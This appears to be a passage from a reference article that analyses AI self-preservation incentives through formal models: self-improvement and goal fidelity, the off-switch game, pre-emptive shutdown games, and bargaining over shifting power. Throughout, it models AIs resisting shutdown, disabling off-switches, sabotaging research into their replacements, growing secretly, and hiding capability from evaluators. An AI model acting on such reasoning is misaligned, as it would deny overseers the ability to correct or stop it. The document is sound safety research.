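Growth can make this bargain more attractive. Suppose that, at each step, sharing its goal halves the agent's paperclip output but removes a 10 per cent risk of shutdown. With γ = 0.9 and no growth, sharing is worth 5, slightly less than the 5.26 the agent expects if it doesn't share. With 5 per cent growth per step, sharing is worth 9.1 and not sharing 6.7. (These and all later calculations in this section are this reference's own, unless a source is named.) But Miller and colleagues expect an AI that rapidly becomes the most powerful agent around to keep its original goal, because how others treated it would no longer matter to it. They think an AI among many evenly matched rivals might give up almost all of its original goal to survive.

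### Why an AI might decline to improve

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do to it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a real AI usually wouldn't know, and that this gives it a strong reason not to improve itself. Humans have reason to fear a more capable system whose goals differ from theirs, and an AI considering creating a more capable successor has the same reason.

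An AI could try to pass on its goal by giving its successor the same objective function, the formula that scored its own output in training, but this may not give them a shared goal. If a paperclip-making AI's formula credits each system only with the paperclips that it makes itself, the successor will be a rival. Using one formula to score both systems together could avoid this, but the successor might still learn a different goal from it. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system comes to value something that merely went along with high scores in training. For example, the original AI might have learned to value bending wire into paperclip shapes, while its successor discovers that casting them is quicker and learns to value that.

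Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. Only opened chests earned it reward, but during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. An AI can't avoid this problem by copying the values it has actually learned, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret. Salib adds that the same problem arises whether the AI builds a second system or retrains itself, since what matters is whether the goal survives.

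Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its goal. Salib expects recognition to come first, because most people can follow the argument, while only a few can improve on the best AI systems and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level capability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

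Some improvements seem to carry little of this risk. An AI could run on faster chips, add memory or attach a calculator without retraining anything. Salib agrees that better hardware is safer, but says the AI would need to take many visible steps to get it, perhaps including building a chip factory. He also thinks a large gain in speed could itself change what a system prioritises. That worry seems weaker than the one about retraining, and it leaves an AI considerable room to improve.

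An AI might also try to protect its goals by keeping a backup, changing itself in small steps and undoing any that went wrong. Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, replied that an altered AI wouldn't want to change back, because it would want to preserve its new goals. The AI could leave an unaltered copy in charge of the backup, but the copy would then have to control a more capable system, which is the same problem humans face with AI.

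Salib's argument is also less reassuring than it seems if simple goals are easier to check and preserve than complicated ones. A paperclip maximiser might then confidently improve itself while an AI with humane and complicated values held back. But nobody has shown that simple goals have this advantage.

The AI may also have no say in whether a successor is built. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer describes companies that now aim for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. He asked a publicly available AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and it did both without further guidance. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI and so posed no threat to it. The test shows that a current system will do this kind of work on request, but not whether it would build a system more capable than itself.

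Competition could override an AI's caution too. Conitzer analyses a game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings that party a benefit of 1 and both parties an expected harm of r. If r is 1.5 and the harms add up, neither should start, whatever the other does. But if a second process would add no further harm, each party should start only if it expects the other to. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, where once one lights candles, the other might as well do so too. He has companies and countries in mind, but two AIs could face the same choice. Salib thinks AIs would find it easier than humans to agree to hold back, because they might be able to read each other's code.

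### When the gain is worth the risk

Salib shows that an AI has a reason not to improve itself, but an expected-utility maximiser would weigh this reason against the gain from improving. Suppose that each improvement multiplies the agent's reward by G and preserves its goal with probability q. If the goal changes, the future is worth zero to the original agent, as it would be after shutdown. Each improvement therefore multiplies the expected value of later rewards by Gq, so improving is worthwhile only if q exceeds 1/G.

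The break-even fidelity is 0.990 for an improvement of 1 per cent, 0.952 for 5 per cent, 0.667 for 50 per cent and 0.5 for a doubling. The agent's patience doesn't affect these figures, but it does affect how much the agent gains or loses. The table shows an agent with γ = 0.9 that improves by 5 per cent at every step. The last column gives C* for a 10 per cent shutdown risk, calculated as in Saklakov's model.

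| Goal fidelity q | Value of the agent's future | C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.98 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Never improves | 10.0 | 3.7 |

At q = 0.95, the agent does better by never improving. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing its goal at each step removes about a third of what growth adds to C*. Growth therefore strengthens the self-preservation incentive only to the extent that the agent expects to keep its goal.

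If a successor whose goals have changed would do harm, the agent should require higher fidelity. In Salib's example, an AI puts its successor in charge of collecting steel, then finds the successor dismantling the computers the original runs on. If a changed successor were as bad for the original goal as losing ten more steps of reward, the break-even fidelity for a 5 per cent improvement would rise from 0.952 to 0.976.

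The size of each improvement also matters. Fourteen improvements of 5 per cent nearly double an agent's capability, but if each has a fidelity of 0.95, the goal has only a 49 per cent chance of surviving them all. A single rewrite that doubled capability at the same fidelity would be much safer, since the goal would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving. In practice, larger rewrites probably have lower fidelity, because a successor becomes much more capable by finding strategies that the original never considered.

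An agent with linear utility and a fidelity of 0.99 would keep improving by 5 per cent forever, because Gq is about 1.04. Yet its goal has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 improvements and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. The agent accepts the near-certain loss of its goal for a small chance of an enormous reward. The bounded agent from earlier, with utility 2 − 1/A, would stop after 22 improvements, when it was nearly three times as capable as at the start, because a further 5 per cent of capability would add too little utility to justify a 1 per cent risk to its goal. Salib's prediction of a pause therefore fits agents with bounded utility better than those with linear utility.

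### Proving that a successor can be trusted

An agent could avoid gambling on its successor if it could prove in advance that the successor would serve its goal. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, calls an agent tiling if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. The agent would trust these later versions because of a formal proof that whatever they conclude is true.

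Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe for its goal. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions, because predicting them would require it to be as capable as the successor. It needs a general proof that anything the successor proves safe really is safe.

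Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It shows that one can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" from these axioms only for statements that one can already prove. An agent that reasons from such axioms therefore can't prove that they are trustworthy in general, and so can't prove it for a successor that uses them. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

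The agent can vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor can vouch for one with weaker axioms still, but the chain eventually ends. If the agent's axioms are strong enough to allow ten rewrites, it can become 1.6 times as capable when each rewrite improves it by 5 per cent, and 58 times as capable when each improves it by 50 per cent. An agent that gains more from each rewrite therefore becomes more capable before it runs out of successors it can trust.

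An expected-utility maximiser needs only a fidelity above 1/G, not a proof. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, considers an agent that predicts its successor's best action imperfectly. In this analysis, the prediction error carries over into the final result without growing, but it remains an obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

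### Testing each improvement

Developers usually test a new version instead of proving anything about it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies what such tests can guarantee. It defines a gate as a program that always reaches a decision to accept or reject a proposed update. A gate is sound if it accepts only true improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no gate can be both when any program can be proposed as an update.

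The proof builds an update that the gate classifies wrongly. Suppose that a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and that the present agent scores 0. The update contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the update's own code. If the gate accepts, the update outputs 0, so the gate accepts an update that is no better than the present agent. If the gate rejects, the update outputs 1, so the gate misses a real improvement. Moser and colleagues say the mathematical tools are old and their contribution is applying them to self-improvement.

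Making the gate's decisions partly random doesn't help if the gate must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update. Letting it search a list of proposals for one improvement, instead of judging each proposal, doesn't help either. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an adversary to find the update that defeats it, but that update still exists.

A gate can be sound if it accepts only updates that come with a proof. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, so an agent may have to choose between fidelity and speed. If proofs let it grow by 1 per cent per step with perfect fidelity, while tests let it grow by 5 per cent, testing is better only if its fidelity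 exceeds 1.01/1.05, or about 0.962.

A gate can be both sound and complete if the score is changed to credit programs only for finishing within a fixed time. The gate can then run each of a limited number of proposals for that long and compare the results. The update that defeated the unlimited gate does not work here, because running the gate takes longer than the time limit.

The limited score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each make an agent quick at one more task but unable to do another. Suppose the agent can at first do ten tasks, but all too slowly to get any credit. After five updates, it does five tasks quickly and can't do the other five at all. Its limited score, measured on a timed test, has risen from 0 to 5, while its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate that is perfect by the limited score accepts every update,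 and the agent never changes its goal or tries to cheat.

The agent's measured growth is positive while its true g is negative. An agent that trusted the timed score would overestimate the value of its future and give up too much to protect it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. A faster improver would need these longer tests more often because it updates more frequently.

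The proof applies only to automatic gates, so Moser and colleagues suggest having people make some of the decisions. Conitzer doubts that people could do this well if recursive self-improvement went very far. He considers three outcomes: an AI like today's but much better at digital work, an AI that also acts widely in the physical world for reasons people can follow, and an AI whose way of thinking people can't follow at all. He compares asking people for their views in the last case to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. He knows of no good framework for predicting which outcome will occur.

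Some researchers hope to have AI systems align their successors. Conitzer agrees that this help could be useful, but points out that if people hand over the work completely, creating the first such system is the last alignment work they do. High fidelity in every later generation would then preserve that system's goal, whether or not it was the right one.

### Accepting a better replacement

An agent can care about its goal without caring whether it is the one to achieve it. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, it values each paperclip the same whoever makes it. It loses its reason to survive if its shutdown makes way for a system that will make more paperclips than it would. Salib notes that an AI might "accept replacement gladly" if the more powerful system were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

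An agent whose goal refers to itself, such as maximising the paperclips that it makes, gains nothing from another system's output. Salib thinks such goals are likely to be common, because training generally rewards a system for what that system does. Whether a chess machine would accept a better replacement depends on whether its goal is for good chess machines to win games or to win them itself.

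Suppose an agent's goal doesn't refer to the agent itself, and the agent improves by 2 per cent per step. With γ = 0.9, its future is worth 12.2. Its developers offer to replace it with a system that starts at the same capability but improves by 5 per cent per step. The replacement's future is worth 18.2 if it shares the agent's goal and nothing otherwise. The agent should accept if the probability that the replacement shares its goal is above 12.2/18.2, or about 0.67. The table gives this threshold for other growth rates.

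| Agent's own growth per step | Replacement grows at 5% | Replacement grows at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 4% | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.18 |

An agent is more reluctant to be replaced the faster it would improve, and less reluctant the faster its replacement would improve. Rapid progress could therefore weaken an existing agent's incentive to preserve itself if it speeds up new systems more than existing ones. These thresholds assume that neither system's goal changes later. If the replacement improved at 5 per cent but kept its goal with a fidelity of only 0.95 at each step, its future would be worth only 9.8 to the agent, which should refuse to be replaced even if the two goals were identical at the start.

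Replacement can also weaken the incentive to remove a standing shutdown risk. Suppose that the agent growing at 2 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at each step. If nothing would replace it, it would give up 5.4 steps of reward to remove the risk. If its overseers would instead install the faster system at the capability the agent had reached, and never switch it off, the agent would give up only 0.6 steps, given a 50 per cent chance that the new system shares its goal. Above about 57 per cent, it would give up nothing, because the attempt uses up a step and shutdown is no longer much of a loss.

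Migliarini and colleagues found that language models objected less to a fine-tuned version of themselves than to a competitor. This finding would fit this account if the models expected the fine-tuned version to share more of their goals.

Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research into better systems, partly because people tend to stop running obsolete ones. An agent whose goal doesn't refer to itself would have this reason for sabotage only if it expected the new systems to have a different goal. It should often expect this. Overseers who replace an agent because they dislike its goal will try to give the new system a different one, so the two are very unlikely to share a goal. The replacement is then worth almost nothing to the agent, however fast the replacement improves, and the agent has as much reason to resist as if it were being switched off without a replacement.

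## Overseers who can respond, and growth that depends on them

So far the shutdown risk p has worked like the chance of a lightning strike: it tells the agent nothing, and it stays the same whatever the agent does. But real overseers switch a system off for reasons, and they may act sooner if it seems to be improving too fast. They may also own the chips and factories that its improvement depends on. (All calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

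### Letting a human decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan worth U to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so it sees a 16 per cent chance that the plan would do harm. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the human is rational and allows the plan only when U is positive, waiting turns every harmful outcome into a zero and is worth 1.083. The robot gains 0.083 by leaving its off-switch alone, so its self-preservation incentive Δ is −0.083. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also write Δ, but for the incentive to allow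 shutdown, so their sign is the opposite.)

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human's decision than by acting immediately or switching itself off, and that it does strictly better if it has any doubt about whether U is positive or negative. The robot loses nothing by waiting and learns the sign of U from the human's decision. This advantage disappears if the human presses the switch at random, as Saklakov's overseers do, because the robot then does at least as well by choosing for itself whichever of acting and stopping it expects to be better.

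The table shows how different kinds of improvement affect the gain. The last column gives the largest human error at which waiting is still worthwhile.

| Robot's situation | Mean of U | Standard deviation | Gain from waiting for a rational human | Largest tolerable error β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| All stakes ten times as large | 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Half the uncertainty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.125 |
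| Better plan, same uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.25 |

With a rational human, none of these changes affects the robot's decision, because the gain is always positive. But a gain of 0.004 disappears as soon as the human makes a few mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human who allows the plan with probability

1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and at very large β the human chooses almost at random. At β = 0.5 the human wrongly blocks a plan worth 1 about 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows a plan worth −1 equally often. For a given β, mistakes are rarer when the plan's value is further from zero.

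For this kind of human, the condition for waiting comes down to

β < σ²/(2μ),

where μ is the mean of U (taken to be positive) and σ its standard deviation. When β equals the right-hand side, the loss from blocking good plans exactly cancels the gain from blocking bad ones.

Growth that multiplies all the stakes by ten also multiplies the tolerable error by ten. If human mistakes grow in proportion to the stakes, the robot's reason to wait doesn't change, and if they grow more slowly, it gets stronger. Halving the uncertainty cuts the tolerable error to a quarter, which gives the robot less reason to wait.

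Suppose β is always a fifth of μ, and the robot's uncertainty starts out as large as μ. If learning reduces that uncertainty by 10 per cent per step relative to μ, the robot stops deferring to the human at step 5. If learning reduces it by 2 per cent per step, the robot stops at step 23. The timing is the same whether the stakes grow by 5 or by 50 per cent per step, because it depends on how fast the robot's uncertainty shrinks relative to human error. A robot that improves itself faster may well learn faster too, but then the learning makes it stop deferring, not the growth in stakes.

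### Reasons to doubt the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to assuming that the human is rational. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch, because the car knows fairly well what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge of that. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes from the model that a robot has less incentive to let people switch it off if it is too certain of what they want and knows them to be irrational. A sufficiently advanced agent might see all its overseers as the car sees the toddler. That could be a mistake even if it knew their preferences perfectly, since they might know a fact about the world that it had missed.

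A designer could try to keep the agent uncertain, but this makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. When the robot had more actions to choose from, giving it the same incentive to wait reduced its value more. Self-improvement usually adds options, so it would increase the loss of value from oversight even if the agent learned nothing new about people.

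Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could find out U without asking anyone, it would get the same 1.083 and would prefer this to asking a human who sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such a robot might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide. An agent that keeps improving will probably find more ways to learn about U without the human.

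*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* suggests a way to get an agent to obey shutdown commands without relying on its doubt about the plan. In its version of the game, the human sends a shutdown command separately from any information about which plan is better. The command works as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task, so an agent that became certain about the task would still have a reason to obey.

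None of this helps with an agent whose goals don't depend on what people want. If the chess machine's owners try to switch it off, that gives it no information about how to win more games.

### Overseers who act first

Saklakov considers overseers who know that the agent may resist. The overseers choose whether to trust it or shut it down pre-emptively, while the agent chooses whether to cooperate or fight. He describes most of the payoffs only in words such as "high" and "low". The table assigns them numbers for an agent with γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and C = 3, with the overseers' payoff first in each cell.

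| | Agent cooperates | Agent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers trust it | 10, 5.26 | −100, 6.00 |
| Overseers shut it down first | 0, 0 | −10, −3 |

Saklakov claims that if Δ is zero or more, no peaceful equilibrium exists. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. Here Δ is 0.74, so an agent that expects the overseers to trust it will fight. The overseers foresee this and shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that in the only equilibrium, both sides attack.

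The first half of the claim holds in this example, but the second half depends on what the agent gets when both sides attack, which Saklakov calls only "low". If the agent has a fair chance of winning and expects more than zero, the second half holds too. If it would be shut down anyway and would lose C as well, as in the table, it does better not to fight overseers who are about to strike. In that case no pair of definite choices is stable, because the overseers would rather trust an agent that isn't going to fight, but the agent will fight if they trust it.

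In the only equilibrium, both sides then choose at random. The overseers strike first 20 per cent of the time, the agent fights 10 per cent of the time, and peace prevails in 72 per cent of cases even though Δ is positive. If the agent grows by 5 per cent per step whatever happens, the overseers strike first 71 per cent of the time and peace prevails in only 26 per cent of cases. The agent still fights 10 per cent of the time, because its chance of fighting must leave the overseers indifferent between striking first and not, and this depends on their payoffs, which its growth hasn't changed. Faster improvement therefore makes conflict more likely here only because the overseers strike first more often.

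A deeper problem with the claim is that Saklakov calculates Δ with the same shutdown risk p even when the overseers trust the agent. If trust means that they won't switch it off, p is zero, and cooperating is worth 10 to the agent. Fighting is worth only 9 − C, because it uses up a step and there is no shutdown risk for it to remove. The agent then loses 1 + C by fighting, however patient it is and however fast it improves, as long as the values are finite. Trust and cooperation therefore form an equilibrium after all.

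If the agent does better by fighting back than by submitting when the overseers strike first, mutual attack is also an equilibrium. Under this reading, the game has both the peaceful and the dangerous equilibrium that Saklakov describes when introducing it. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do, and therefore on whether the overseers can credibly promise not to use the switch.

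### When growth alarms the overseers

Overseers who see an agent improving quickly are more likely to raise p, the chance of shutdown at each step. If they raise it from 0.1 to 0.2 for the agent with γ = 0.9 that grows by 5 per cent per step, C*, the most it is worth giving up to remove the risk, rises from 10.5 to 13.1. With no growth and p at 0.1, C* was 3.7, so most of the increase still comes from growth itself. However high overseers raise p, C* can't exceed 16.2, its value when shutdown at the next step is certain.

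Alarm also affects when an agent resists. At p = 0.1, an agent with a fixed cost C of 9 does best to wait two steps before resisting. At p = 0.2 it resists at once, because waiting has become too dangerous. An agent with a cost of 20 waits 12 steps instead of 19, and its chance of lasting that long falls from 14 to 7 per cent. The higher risk therefore strengthens this agent's incentive to resist but halves the chance that it ever does. Overseers who don't know C can't tell which of the two agents they are dealing with.

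An agent that can control its own growth rate may choose not to grow, to avoid alarming its overseers. If it never resists, growing at 5 per cent with p = 0.2 is worth 4.1 to it, while not growing with p = 0.1 is worth 5.3. Growing in secret would be better still, worth 6.7 if its overseers never find out.

Mohseni proves a related result about AIs hiding their capability. Suppose that humans would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it, that such AIs are not too common, and that an AI loses less by hiding than it can expect to gain by continuing. Then in every equilibrium where each AI follows a definite rule, all the highly capable AIs hide their capability, including the aligned ones if they value being able to continue. Overseers could then not tell from evaluations how capable a system is, or whether it is hiding something because its goals are bad. Mohseni therefore advises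 against basing decisions to halt AI on capability alone.

### When growth depends on human industry

The agents above kept growing after they resisted. Potapov (June 2026) doubts that an AI could keep growing after resisting while it still relies on human industry. An AI setting up factories on Mars, for example, could get most of its bulk material from local rock, ice and carbon dioxide. But for a long time it would need precision parts, special tools and replacements from Earth, and a fight with humans would interrupt those supplies.

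Potapov argues that this can make Saklakov's Δ negative, but he gives no figures. A simple way to add them is to assume that the agent's reward grows only while it cooperates, and stays at its present level forever once the agent resists. With γ = 0.9, a secure future is then worth 9 before subtracting C, whatever the growth rate, while a risky future under human control is worth more the faster the reward grows.

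| Growth per step | C* if growth continues either way | C* if growth stops when the agent resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| 1% | 4.49 | 3.50 |
| 5% | 10.49 | 2.31 |
| 10% | 89.83 | −0.17 |

In the last column, faster improvement weakens the self-preservation incentive. At 10 per cent growth, C* is below zero, so the agent would accept a 10 per cent risk of shutdown at every step even if it could remove the risk without penalty. The agent in the middle column is identical except for where its growth comes from, and it would give up almost 90 steps of reward to remove that risk.

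The agent accepts the risk when

G(1 − p) > 1 − ((1 − γ)/γ)².

For a patient agent the right-hand side is almost 1, so growth must roughly offset the risk of shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, growth of 1 per cent per step is just enough. The same growth raised this agent's C* to about 9,900 when it could keep growing without its overseers, so patience magnifies the effect of growth in both directions.

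The result doesn't require complete dependence, but it is sensitive to how much the agent can grow alone. If the agent grows by 5 per cent with human help and could grow by 1.4 per cent without it, C* returns to 3.74. Dependence also makes the agent more willing to accept its off-switch only if its overseers don't use the switch too readily. If 5 per cent growth alarms them into raising p to 0.2, C* rises from 2.31 to 4.90, which is higher than if the agent had never grown.

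The agent's restraint can also be temporary. If C is fixed at 3 and the agent grows by 5 per cent per step while it cooperates, resisting today is worse than never resisting. But its reward still outgrows the cost, and after 11 steps it will resist if it is still running, which has a 31 per cent chance. At 10 per cent growth it never resists, because each further step of cooperation is worth more to it than independence, however small C becomes relative to its reward.

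Potapov expects restraint to last for a different reason. In this account, p eventually falls to zero without the agent having to fight, and an agent that expects this to happen soon has little reason to fight now. Suppose that the agent grows by 5 per cent and faces p = 0.1 until it has built its own industry, then keeps growing without any risk. C* is 1.9 if building the industry takes 20 steps, almost exactly zero if it takes 10, and −2.8 if it takes 5.

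The AI's overseers may find its independence less comforting. Potapov acknowledges that independence wouldn't make an AI benevolent, but argues that it would remove two reasons for conflict, since the AI would no longer need Earth's resources or fear its off-switch. Mohseni accepts that an AI may leave humans alone if it can get what it wants without taking anything from them, but thinks this unlikely if its goals are insatiable, because it would then want their land, energy and materials too. By then humans would have lost the leverage they had while the AI depended on them. They can foresee this as well as the AI can, so they have a reason to act before it happens.

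### Wars over shifting power

Political scientists have studied this situation in relations between states. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, when war is destructive and risky and there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer. One of his answers is that the states may be unable to trust each other to keep to it.

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because someone who trusts wrongly once is dead and can't retaliate. Saklakov's game has the same irreversible penalty for misplaced trust, but only the agent is tempted to betray a peaceful opponent. The overseers would rather keep an agent that cooperates, so a believable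 promise from the agent would be enough to keep the peace.

A rising power has particular trouble making such a promise. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant about each other. Goldstein (2025) applies this theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to AI systems of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. He expects their power to shift quickly, partly because of recursive self-improvement, and argues that humans therefore couldn't rely on an AI to keep honouring a bargain.

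A small example shows how the speed of self-improvement matters. Humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 now and another worth 1 ten steps later. If they fight now, the winner takes both pots, but the war destroys 20 per cent of each. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so war now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to the humans. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer the humans at most the whole first pot. From the second, it will concede only what the humans could then get by fighting. Suppose also that the AI's odds of victory rise in proportion to its capability.

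| AI's growth per step | AI's chance of winning later | Most that peace can offer humans | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 41% | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 96% | 1.03 | 1.12 |

At 5 per cent growth there is plenty of room for a deal, but at 50 per cent humans do better to attack now, even if the AI offers them everything it can today. They would accept if the AI could bind itself to give them another tenth of the second pot. The AI would gladly do this, but it can't make the promise binding, because it will have no reason to keep it once it is strong.

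The AI itself does better by waiting. At 50 per cent growth, it would rather receive nothing now and 0.97 later than fight immediately, which is worth only 0.48 to it. Considered alone, faster improvement makes it more peaceful in the short run, just as a growing agent in Saklakov's model may delay resistance. The danger comes from its opponents, who have the most to fear from waiting and so may attack early. Goldstein notes that a rising power that expects such an attack may strike first, so the AI's growth can indirectly give it a reason to fight now.

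Humans would also be less inclined to attack if war were more damaging. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) states the general result that a declining power refrains from attacking only if its own losses from war are high enough. In the example, if war destroyed 30 per cent of each pot instead of 20, attacking would be worth 0.98 to the humans, less than the first pot alone, so a deal would be possible at any growth rate. Economic dependence could therefore restrain both sides, because fighting would deprive the AI of its source of growth and humans of what the AI produces for them.

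Mohseni's version replaces war with a decision to halt the development of more capable and independent AI. Humans halt development if they expect to be worse off under the later bargain than under the present one. Sometimes halting hurts both sides, and they could avoid this if the AI could commit in advance to a later division. But the commitment would have to bind a system that might eventually outthink whoever enforced it. Mohseni thinks the commitment is most likely to work if the two sides agree on it while humans can still halt development.

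An imperfect promise may still be reassuring. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear what it would do with powerful AI. According to the paper, reassurance is likely to be difficult if rivals are sure they would be attacked, but could be very effective if they are uncertain, because it only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would start a war. Overseers who are unsure about an AI's goals might respond similarly, although it is harder to check the intentions of a system that nobody fully understands.

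Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities increase. In the example, a deal remains possible as long as the AI grows by less than about 29 per cent per step. But he also points out that some bargains themselves change the balance of power, such as those over an AI's right to improve itself or its off-switch. An AI that agrees to improve more slowly, or to keep a working off-switch, will be weaker in every later negotiation than if it had refused. It has to trust humans not to exploit that weakness, just as humans would otherwise have had to trust the AI not to exploit its greater power.
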